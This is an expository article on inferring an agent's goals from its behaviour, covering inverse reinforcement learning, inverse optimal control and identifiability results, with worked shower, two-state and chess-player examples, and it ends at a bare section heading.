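# Inferring an Agent's Goal from Its Behaviour: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Identification of Control Systems

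## What an observer sees and what it has to assume

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot, a computer program or even a thermostat. Several fields study this problem. In machine learning it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the search for a reward function that would account for the behaviour. Control theorists have an older version, inverse optimal control (IOC), in which they look for a cost function, usually for continuous movement under known physics. Control engineers also use system identification to estimate how a system's output depends on its input, and some psychologists use a similar method, applying disturbances to find out what a person is holding steady. Researchers who study imitation in children and robots ask how a learner can reproduce the result a demonstrator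 intended without repeating the movements.

Suppose a watcher outside a shower curtain can see only a hand turning the hot tap back and forth by varying amounts. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, use the shower as an example of purpose. The bather wants the water comfortable and adjusts the tap to compensate when other people in the building draw on the hot supply. But a plumber testing a stiff valve or a bored child could produce the same movements. A thermometer in the water would help a great deal, since the temperature would stay roughly level for the bather but swing with the tap for the plumber.

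### Rewards

The vocabulary of IRL comes from models of sequential decisions. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the water temperature and the position of the tap. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here turning the tap towards hot, turning it towards cold or leaving it alone. A trajectory is a record of the states the agent passes through over time, with or without its actions. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives the action in each state, such as "turn towards hot whenever the water is below 37 degrees". A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time. For a bather who likes 38 degrees, it could be −(T − 38)², where T is the water temperature. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about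 35% as much as the same reward now.

Put together, the states, the actions, the reward function, the discount factor and the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s make a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a real shower the water already in the pipe arrives late, so the state has to include it. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

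R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from rewards, and IRL does the reverse. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines IRL as finding the reward that best explains a given policy or set of trajectories, when the observer has the rest of the MDP.

### Feedback loops

Control engineers describe the same bather as one half of a feedback loop. The bather feels the water, compares its temperature with a reference value (the temperature the bather wants), and turns the tap in proportion to the difference. This changes the water's temperature, which the bather feels again. Engineers call the thing being controlled, here the pipes and the water, the plant. A disturbance is anything other than the bather that affects the water, such as colder mains water in winter.

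Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, writes the loop as two simultaneous equations, one for the agent and one for its surroundings. In a stripped-down form, let u be the tap setting, in units that each add one degree, and let d be the temperature the water would have with the hot tap shut. A bather with reference 38 and a gain of 10 (ten units of tap for each degree of error) obeys

u = 10(38 − T), while the plumbing obeys T = u + d.

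With d at 15 degrees, the water settles at 35.9 and the tap at 20.9. If the main cools to 5 degrees, the water drops only to 35.0 and the tap goes up to 30. The ten-degree disturbance moves the water by less than one degree and the hand by about nine units. The goal does not change, so all the hand movement the watcher sees compensates for the colder main. The hand is therefore a poor guide to the goal when the watcher cannot see the disturbance.

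Even the thermometer reading is slightly misleading, because the water settles at 35.9 rather than at the target of 38. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Simulating the Shower Process* (2004) calls this shortfall "offset" and treats it as a property of proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the error. A higher gain makes the offset smaller.

### Two ways of stating a goal

"Maximises a reward" and "keeps a variable at a reference" can describe the same bather. Penalising the distance from a reference turns it into a reward, such as −(T − 38)². This reward has the right goal but predicts slightly the wrong behaviour, since an agent that maximised it would hold the water at exactly 38. Adding a small penalty for opening the tap changes the reward to −(T − 38)² − 0.1u². With T = u + d, the best setting is then u = 10(38 − T), which is the feedback rule above. In the settled state,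 a bather who corrects errors weakly therefore behaves the same at every value of d as one who optimises perfectly but prefers to use less hot water.

The match is harder to get before the water temperature settles. *World of Showers*, a textbook chapter built around a shower simulator, describes people repeatedly overshooting and undershooting the temperature they have in mind. The squared-error reward represents this reference temperature well enough, but the people are not maximising that reward.

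A reward can be converted into a fixed reference only if some variable has a single best value, the agent can reach and hold that value, and the value stays the same when circumstances change. A trader who wants as much money as possible has no such value. Neither does a traveller who wants the shortest total journey, because that goal concerns the whole path. The reference could be allowed to vary to fit such cases, but then the goal lies in whatever changes the reference, and the observer has to explain that instead.

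### Five things an observer may know

What the watcher at the shower lacked, and what any method of goal inference has to measure or assume, comes under five heads.

1. The recorded signals. A camera on the hand gives actions without temperatures, and a thermometer gives temperatures without actions. The wrong selection can hide a goal completely. Powers (2003), in *PCT and Engineering Control Theory*, describes a simulation in which many control systems act on the same environmental variables, each steadying its own randomly weighted sum of them. They all succeed, and an observer who sees only those variables cannot tell what any one system controls.

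2. The environment model: the observer's account of how states change, with and without the agent's actions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "environment" in this sense, for an MDP without its reward function. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), IRL methods generally take this information as given, either as an explicit transition function or implicitly in trajectories.

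3. The decision rule, which maps a reward function to a policy. Exact maximisation is the simplest. A common softer rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after that action and τ is a "temperature": near zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and at high values it acts almost at random. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores whole sequences of actions with a rule of this family. Apparent randomness may also be the observer's own doing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually put it down to parts of the state that the agent sees and the observer does not.

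4. The agent's beliefs and perceptions. A guest who thinks the tap works the other way round will turn it towards cold in order to get warm. A watcher who credits the guest with a correct picture of the plumbing will infer a taste for cold showers. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) deals with beliefs by assuming that agents know the structure of their task but not its parameters, and tries this out on simulated agents that catch fireflies in virtual reality.

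5. The candidate goals. A watcher who considers only target temperatures will come back with a temperature even for the plumber. Some methods use a short list of destinations with a prior probability for each. Others allow any weighted sum of features that the researcher has picked, which is an infinite set but still a restricted one.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) makes most of these assumptions explicit. Its model combines a prior over goals, a rule for updating plans, a rule for choosing actions from a plan, the transitions between states, and the noise in what the observer records. The agents may plan badly, but they plan from the true state, so the model has no obvious way to represent the guest who is wrong about the tap.

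The observer's assumptions about how the agent turns a goal into actions can be called the demonstrator model. They cover the agent's decision rule, its beliefs, and the noise and limits of its body. The body is a borderline case, since an observer can just as well treat an arm, for example, as part of the physics.

### Predicting, copying, and recovering laws and goals

An observer may want to predict what the agent will do, copy it, recover its control law (the rule connecting what it senses with what it does), or recover its goal. Success at one of these tasks is easy to mistake for success at another.

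An observer can predict behaviour from a regularity alone, whether or not there is a goal behind it. Marken retells William James's comparison of iron filings with Romeo. The filings go to the magnet as reliably as Romeo goes to Juliet, but a card in the way stops them for good, while Romeo climbs the wall. An observer could predict the filings perfectly even though they have no goal. Whether a system is an agent at all is therefore a separate question, and *Agents and Devices* (2018) adapts IRL to answer it by estimating the probability that a trajectory is agent-like instead of a reward function.

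Even when a system is an agent, predicting its behaviour may not be enough to determine what guides it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) construct a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome that also depends on blood pressure. They give two internal models the AI could have, which match on everything an observer could record in the original setting. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under the first model, the expected outcomes are now 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Under the second, they are 0.4 and 0.8, so it chooses treatment 0. The AI's goal is the same in both cases and the observer knows it, but the observer doesn't know the AI's beliefs.

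Rawat and Rust note that a learner with enough pairs of states and actions can reproduce a decision rule without assuming that the actions are optimal. Even a learner that uses IRL can produce a good copy while getting the reward wrong. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward function, though it may never recover that function. A good copy is enough for flying a helicopter, but a copied policy may be useless after a slight change in the environment, while a correct reward still applies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had been very high for so long that past data could not show how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists had to estimate what car owners wanted and use that to predict their behaviour.

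Even an exact control law may still not reveal the agent's goal. Suppose the watcher in the shower example has all the signals and recovers the bather's rule exactly, as u = 380 − 10T. The rule can be written as 10(38 − T), which describes someone who wants 38 degrees and opens the tap from zero. It can also be written as 20 + 10(36 − T), which describes someone who wants 36 degrees and whose habit is to leave the tap at 20. These two bathers respond identically to every disturbance to the water, so no disturbance can distinguish them. If they were given a dial that sets the temperature directly, one would choose 38 and the other 36. To tell them apart beforehand, the watcher needs information about the demonstrator, in this case the bather's tap habits.

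The terminology obscures the difference between copying behaviour and recovering a goal. Arora and Doshi use "inverse optimal control" for learning the mapping from states to actions, which need not involve the hidden reward at all, whereas the term's older meaning is recovering a cost function. The usual scores for IRL obscure the difference too. Comparing two reward functions number by number makes little sense, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Researchers therefore often compare the policies, or the values the policies achieve under the true reward. These are sensible measures of how well a method copies behaviour, but a method can score perfectly on them and still infer the wrong goal.

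### Without which model?

In this literature, "without a model" usually means without a model of the environment. The observer has no explicit account of how states change and must rely on samples of what happened. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, for example, does not assume known dynamics but still uses probabilistic models of the demonstrator's policy and utility. Recent "model-free" IRL algorithms are also model-free only in this sense.

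A method that infers a goal needs a demonstrator model, because nothing else connects goals with actions. Without one, any goal is compatible with any movement. A pure copying method can do without the model because it never refers to goals. The connection is sometimes hard to spot. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a system to infer desires, beliefs and goals. Once trained, the system works from trajectories alone, including earlier ones by the same agent, but during training a simulator supplied the right answers for all three. The paper acknowledges that its inferences can be checked because those answers exist, and it does not argue that behaviour alone would identify an agent's desires, beliefs and goals.

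Stuart Russell was similarly open about what an observer needs when he posed the IRL problem in 1998, in "Learning agents for uncertain environments". He assumed that the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The task is then to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. This gives the observer a complete model of the environment and more sensory information than most observers have, since few know what a bather's skin feels. Sensory inputs are only partial evidence of the agent's beliefs, because an observer who knows that the bather feels cold water may still not know which way the bather thinks the tap turns. Russell put no limit on the candidate rewards. His assumption about how the agent chooses its actions is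 that it is "optimising", and Ng and Russell (2000) kept this assumption when they formulated the problem mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even if the assumption is exactly right, the reward is not unique, because any behaviour is optimal under a reward that is zero everywhere.

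## Theory: which goals fit a behaviour when the decision rule is known

Control theorists met this difficulty more than thirty years before Russell posed his problem. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law and asked for all the performance indices under which it is optimal, where a performance index is a penalty that accumulates over the whole movement. He restricted the question to a linear plant and a linear control law, neither of which changes over time. The agent has one control variable and can measure every state variable. The index is quadratic with constant coefficients, so it penalizes squared deviations and squared effort.

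Under these assumptions he proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if its "return difference" has a size of at least one at every frequency. If the feedback loop is cut and a sine wave is fed in at the cut, the wave travels through the plant and the controller and arrives at the other side. The return difference is the wave that went in minus the wave that came back, divided by the wave that went in. It is also the factor by which feedback shrinks the effect of a disturbance. The shower bather with a gain of 10 has a return difference of 11 once the water settles, which is why a ten-degree drop in the main moved the water by only 10/11 of a degree. An optimal controller of Kalman's type therefore never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency.

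Eight years later, Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, removed Kalman's restriction by letting the index include a product of state and control. They showed that every linear system with nondynamic feedback, which depends only on the present state, is optimal for some quadratic index of this wider kind. For a law u = −Kx, one such index is (u + Kx)², which multiplies out to u² + 2Kxu + K²x². It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the agent follows the law. If the index may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to any sufficiently smooth linear controller with a finite memory.

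The claim that a linear system "behaves optimally" is therefore meaningless until someone specifies which indices are allowed. It can be false if only Kalman's indices are allowed, but it is always true if Kreindler and Jameson's are. Some real payoffs contain cross terms, so an observer can't simply exclude them. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) models firms that advertise a shared trademark. A firm's revenue is price times quantity. The price depends on consumers' goodwill, which is a state, and the firm chooses the quantity, which is a control, so the payoff includes a product of the two.

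### One movement in several plants

Suppose an observer records a quantity x that starts at 1 and shrinks as e^(−2t). The plant obeys x′ = ax + u, where x′ is the rate of change of x, u is the agent's action, and a describes what the plant does when left alone. The agent minimises the total of qx² + u² over all future time. The observer wants to find q, the weight the agent puts on keeping x near zero relative to saving effort.

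The algebraic Riccati equation, which Bernhard and Deschamps set out in its general form, links a quadratic cost to the best feedback. Here it becomes 2aP − P² + q = 0, and the best action is u = −Px. The motion then follows x′ = (a − P)x. To match e^(−2t), a − P must be −2, so P = a + 2. Substituting this into the Riccati equation gives

q = P² − 2aP = 4 − a².

| a | The plant left alone | The agent's action | Inferred q |
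|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | x returns to zero as e^(−2t) | none | 0 |
| 0 | x stays where it is | −2x | 4 |
| 1 | x grows as e^t | −3x | 3 |
| 3 | x grows as e^(3t) | −5x | −5 |

The recording is the same in every row. In the row with a = −2, the motion is passive, like that of a door on a spring closer, so there is no agent and no goal. An observer who wrongly assumed the plant was neutral (a = 0) would infer that the door had a strong preference for being shut.

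With a = 3, no non-negative q works. An optimal agent with a positive q brings x back at the rate √(a² + q), which here is always more than 3. The plant diverges so fast that even an agent that gives the deviation little weight does best to push hard at once, so a return at rate 2 is too slow. Kalman's condition also rules out a = 3, because it requires the squared size of the return difference, (ω² + 4)/(ω² + a²), to be at least 1 at every frequency ω, and this holds only when a lies between −2 and 2. If the index can include a cross term, however, (u + 5x)² makes even this slow return optimal.

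An observer who records u as well as x can determine a. Since x′ = −2x, the plant equation gives a = −2 − u/x, so one reading of both is enough if x is not zero. If u is −3 when x is 1, then a is 1 and q is 3. This works because the observer knows that one unit of u changes x′ by one. If the plant were x′ = ax + bu and b were also unknown, any values of a and b satisfying a + b(u/x) = −2 would fit. Longer recordings would not help, because u/x stays constant. The observer would have to disturb the system or learn about the plant in some other way.

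### Exact optimisers

Once the observer knows a, the example has a single answer, but only because the cost has a single unknown number in it. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out when two cost functions of a much more general form yield the same feedback law under fixed dynamics. For finite MDPs, Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of fitting rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They took the reward to depend only on the state. Label the actions so that a₁ is the one the agent takes in every state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* writes their condition as

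(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore requires the agent's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

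Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B and has two actions, "stay" and "go", where "go" moves it to the other state. If the agent always leaves A and always stays in B, the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit, and so do 0 and a million, so the observer learns which state the agent prefers but not how strongly. The all-zero reward also fits, because it makes both sides of the condition zero in any MDP. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still cites the all-zero reward when calling IRL ill-posed.

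If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, another reward that fits any behaviour is 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for every other action. This is the counterpart of (u + Kx)² and explains the behaviour no better.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward that most clearly separates the agent's policy from the alternatives, and this reward can be found by linear programming. This is a sensible way to get a usable reward for a robot, but an agent's real reward need not be the one that makes its choices look most clear-cut.

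### Noisy optimisers

An agent that sometimes takes the second-best action gives more away, because the frequencies of its choices show how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that follow the softer exp(Q/λ) rule, with λ as the temperature. Such an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to λ times the entropy of its choice, and Q includes the future bonuses. The observer knows the environment, γ, λ and the exact policy π. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

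r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where E is the average over the possible next states s′, and v is any function of the state whatever.

The formula comes from two facts about such an agent. First, λ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of being in state s, including the bonuses. Second, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Substituting for Q and solving for r gives the formula, with V in place of v. The observer knows the policy but not V. The harder part of the proof shows that every choice of v is consistent, because an agent with the resulting reward would have v as its value function.

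Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards, but the policy supplies only 40 independent probabilities, because the five in each state must add up to one. That leaves ten numbers free, one per state. Cao and colleagues ran a simulation of this size with randomly generated rewards and transitions. From six different starting points, their procedure found rewards that reproduced the policy with errors on the order of one in ten thousand, but the rewards were wrong. More data could not have helped, because the procedure already had the exact policy and transition probabilities.

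Suppose the agent in the two-state world now chooses "stay" and "go" with equal probability in both states, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Setting v to zero everywhere gives every action the same reward, log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10 gives a different reward function that fits the same behaviour.

| Reward | Stay in A | Go from A | Stay in B | Go from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
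| Deposit | −0.69 | −9.69 | 0.31 | 9.31 |

The deposit reward works like a deposit that earns interest. Compared with the flat reward, the agent loses 9 when it leaves A, gains 1 for each step it stays in B, and gains 10 when it leaves B. Leaving A takes the agent to a state worth 10 one step later, which at a discount of 0.9 is worth 9 now and exactly offsets the loss. The two actions in A therefore have equal value, and so do the two actions in B. However long an observer watches, they cannot tell from the agent's behaviour whether it has the flat reward or the deposit reward.

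Now suppose the exit from A jams, so "go" leaves the agent where it is. Under the flat reward, the agent still chooses at random. Under the deposit reward, choosing "go" would lose it 9 units of reward with nothing in return, so it chooses "stay" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−9)), or about 0.9999.

### Potential shaping

The term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is an example of potential shaping, which adds an amount that depends on the state to the reward and later subtracts it. Cao and colleagues trace the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to a reward, for any function Υ of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Replacing Υ with −v gives the term in the formula.

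Jamming the door can make the agent behave differently under the deposit reward and the flat one, even though the 1999 result shows that shaping is harmless in every environment. That result attaches the shaping term to the move from s to s′. If the agent loses the 9 only on reaching B, it loses nothing when the door is jammed and still chooses at random. The table, however, subtracts the 9 whenever the agent tries to leave. Averaging the shaping terms into fixed numbers r(s,a) makes no difference while the door works, but the guarantee then does not carry over to an environment with other transitions.

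The linear example has the same ambiguity. In the plant with a = 1, subtracting the cost 3x² + u² from the cost (u + 3x)² leaves 6x(x + u), which is 6x·x′, or three times the rate of change of x². If x ends at zero, this difference adds up over the whole movement to −3 times the square of the starting position. The agent cannot change its starting position, so it acts the same way under both costs. In this plant, the cross term that seemed to make everything optimal is a form of potential shaping.

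Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity for noisy optimisers of this kind. In their model, as is usual in economics, choices look random because they depend on private gains and losses that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that when these hidden shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, this model and the noisy-optimiser model produce identical behaviour from the same reward. An observer therefore cannot tell from states and actions alone whether an agent is choosing at random or acting on hidden reasons.

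*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the ambiguity arises because choice probabilities depend only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so a change that raises all the values equally cannot be detected from behaviour. An observer can always take v = 0, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s), but this treats every preference as a preference for immediate reward and reduces IRL to copying the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a standard form of IRL over rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood.

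### A second environment or discount factor

An observer could learn more by also watching the agent with the door jammed. Both actions then leave the agent in A, so its future is the same whichever it picks, and its choices depend only on the immediate rewards. If it still tries the door half the time, staying and going must give the same reward in A. Then v(A) = v(B), so the reward is an unknown constant.

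Cao and colleagues prove the general version for two environments, or two discount factors, with the same reward in both. Each policy alone leaves one unknown number per state, so with n states there are 2n unknowns. The two versions of the formula must give the same reward for every state and action, which with k actions gives nk equations. The rank condition requires these equations to leave nothing free except an added constant. When it holds, at most one reward fits both policies, up to that constant.

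Changing the discount factor separates present from future rewards in much the same way. An agent with γ = 0 considers only immediate rewards, so under the deposit reward it would hardly ever leave A, even with a working door. When Cao and colleagues added a policy optimal for γ = 0.25 to the original one for γ = 0.95 in the 10-state simulation, they recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. They also prove that two different discount factors are always enough for one-dimensional linear systems with quadratic rewards and noisy control.

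A known deadline can also help identify the reward. If the reward stays the same from step to step, an observer who knows what the final state is worth can infer the immediate rewards from the last choice, and how the agent weighs the future from earlier choices. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps and different sequences of actions spread its time over the states in sufficiently varied ways.

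The second environment is useful in practice only if it differs enough from the first. Suppose that the exit from A fails one time in a hundred instead of always. The rank condition still holds, so in principle the two policies are enough to distinguish the deposit reward from the flat one. But an agent in A would now choose "stay" about 51% of the time under the deposit reward, against 50% under the flat reward, and the observer would need thousands of visits to A to detect the difference. Cao and colleagues note more generally that equations which only just have a unique solution magnify any error in the estimated policies.

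For exact optimisers, more environments are necessary. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with Amin and Singh's 2016 finding that a set of suitably chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant. The behaviour of exact optimisers never determines the scale, and a constant reward fits anything they do. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may need less. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer if the observed environments have linearly independent transition matrices, even if the reward is not fully identified.

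### Fixing some rewards in advance

With only one environment, an observer can narrow the set by making an assumption about the reward, commonly that it depends on the state alone. In the two-state world this rules out the deposit reward, which gives different amounts for staying and going, and leaves only the flat one. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption is strong, because in most cases there are more equations than unknowns and no state-only reward fits a given policy. Even a state-only reward that fits may not be unique. If the agent's states alternate strictly between mornings and evenings, a bonus of c every morning and a penalty of c/γ every evening cancel out and don't affect the agent's choices.

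Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Kang's example, Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the analyst can specify the cost of a new engine without inferring it from behaviour. Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's proof that fixing the anchor's reward is enough to identify the other rewards, for an anchor reward of zero and a temperature of one.

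1. The log of the probability of each action, minus that of the anchor, gives the difference between their Q values.
2. For the anchor action, V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor|s). The observer knows everything in this equation except V, and since γ is below one, it has exactly one solution.
3. With V in hand, the Q values follow, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each leaves the reward.

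In the two-state world, let "stay" be the anchor, with a reward of zero in both states. The second step gives V = 0.69/0.1 = 6.9 in both A and B, and the third gives a reward of zero for "go" as well, so the result is the flat reward up to a constant. If the true reward for "stay" is −0.69 in A and 0.31 in B, and the observer anchors it at those values, the same steps give V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10 and recover the deposit reward exactly.

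The choice of anchor affects an observer's predictions, though not how well the reward fits the observed behaviour. Whatever anchor values the observer chooses, some reward with those values will fit a noisy optimiser's policy, which is why Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction". But an observer who anchors at zero when the agent faces the deposit reward will match its behaviour perfectly only until the exit jams, and will then expect it to keep trying the door. The anchor therefore needs evidence from outside the behavioural record, such as the price of an engine.

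### Finite data and interacting agents

So far the observer has known the policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how quickly the error shrinks when the observer instead has n recorded trajectories of a fixed length. Their learner looks for a weighted sum of chosen features that, used as the reward, would make a noisy optimiser behave like the demonstrator. In earlier guarantees for IRL, the error bound shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth took a hundred times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n, which takes only ten times as many. This rate applies to the squared error in the weights and to how much worse the learned reward predicts the demonstrator's trajectories than the best candidate reward would. They also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when transitions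 are deterministic and the true reward is among the candidates. The guarantees do not require the demonstrations to cover every state, and they hold for continuous states and actions.

In their result about the weights, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error in a way that gives more importance to weights that affect behaviour strongly, and none to mistakes that leave behaviour unchanged. The estimate therefore converges quickly on the set of rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well, but within that set it may not get any closer to the agent's own reward.

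*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents that respond to one another. As in the one-agent case, an observer who sees only a single fixed pair of policies cannot recover the exact reward if the linear equations relating rewards to policies have no unique solution. The paper instead considers the weaker goal of finding a reward that leaves an agent's best responses approximately unchanged, and shows that a single fixed pair is sometimes not enough even for that.

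Rare actions also make the reward harder to recover. The paper's error bound for exact recovery grows with the inverse of the probability of the rarest action, and in the worst case this growth is exponential. In the jammed room, for example, an agent with the deposit reward tries the door about once in 8,000 visits. An observer who has never seen it do so can tell that trying the door must be much worse than staying, but not how much worse.

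### Applying the theorems to a real agent

All these results assume a decision rule, and observing one policy in one environment cannot test that assumption. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward for every policy that assigns each action a nonzero probability, including a policy generated at random. Similarly, Kreindler and Jameson's result shows that every linear feedback law is optimal for some objective. Finding a reward that fits is therefore no evidence that the agent was optimising anything.

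Observing the agent in more environments makes it possible to test the assumptions behind the inference. In the two-state world, observing the agent with the exit working and then with it jammed yields four probabilities. The reward has four entries, but only three numbers affect behaviour, because adding the same constant to every entry changes nothing. Some combinations of the four probabilities therefore fit no reward. An observer who saw such a combination would know that an assumption had failed, but not whether it was the decision rule, the discount factor or the assumption that the reward stayed the same. This last assumption is a substantial one. An experimenter can change a simulated agent's discount factor without changing its reward, but among people a different discount factor usually belongs to a different person, who may also want different things.

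*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, warns that when an observer leaves something out of the state, the learned reward can reflect the agent's beliefs or constraints. Suppose the agent in A faces the deposit reward and does not know that the exit has jammed, so it still expects to reach B and keeps trying the door half the time. An observer who assumes that the agent knows about the jam will apply the two-environment theorem correctly but wrongly conclude that the reward is flat. The observer will then expect the agent to keep trying the door after it learns about the jam, but the agent will stop.

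## Theory: which goals fit when the decision rule is unknown

The observer in the jammed-exit example had the right decision rule and was wrong only about what the agent believed. Someone observing people usually doesn't know the decision rule either, because people forget, plan badly, give in to temptation and misjudge odds, and nobody has written down a rule that covers all of this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn from behaviour when the decision rule and the reward must be inferred together.

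They call the decision rule a planner, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. A planner-reward pair fits if p(R), the policy that planner p produces from reward R, equals the observed policy π. In their setting, the observer knows the environment exactly and knows what the agent would do in every state, so further watching would add no information.

Even so, every reward fits the behaviour. One possible planner returns π whatever reward it receives, so pairing it with any R reproduces what the person does. A second environment, which helped so much when the decision rule was known, does not help here, because the planner can return what the person does in each environment.

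### A chess player who loses

Suppose a man plays chess every evening and nearly always loses. The natural explanation is that he wants to win but plays badly. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three other explanations that fit every move he makes or would make.

1. He is perfectly rational, and his reward is 1 for the move he actually makes in each position and 0 for any other move.
2. He is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the move with the lowest reward. His reward is −1 for the moves he makes and 0 for the rest.
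3. He wants nothing, so his reward is zero everywhere, and his planner produces his moves without consulting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Each pair puts the whole record of his play into one half and leaves the other almost empty.

The opposite of the natural account fits the player's moves equally well. If we negate his reward, so that he wants to lose, and give him a planner that treats any reward as the old planner would treat its negative, the two changes cancel and his moves stay the same. His mistakes would be very odd for someone who wanted to lose, since he takes a free queen when he sees one, while a competent player trying to lose would give away his own queen in the opening. But an observer can call these mistakes odd only by already having a view of how people go wrong, which can't be inferred from the moves alone.

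### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When too many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Any pair that fits also yields the policy, because one short instruction applies the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
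2. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a degenerate pair. For the rational chess player, the reward is "1 if the move matches the program's output, otherwise 0", and the planner is "pick the highest number".
3. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest pair there could be.
4. A sensible pair has to contain more than the policy. It must specify how far each move falls short of what the man wanted, and this takes extra length.

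The fourth step is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of these effects. They also cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. These findings suggest that the distinction between goals and mistakes comes from the observer rather than the data, but they do not prove that no short program could draw it.

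Simplicity fails to single out a sensible pair even without the fourth step. By the third step's argument, such a pair can be at most a few lines shorter than the degenerate ones, which is too little to favour it strongly. Its mirror image is just as hard to exclude, because it is only two minus signs longer.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negating a reward or finding its maximum, have short programs. This seems fair, because the designer of such a language would already need to know the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the planner that ignores its reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three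 degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet this requirement by using one of them in half of the positions and another in the rest.

### Reward, beliefs and patience

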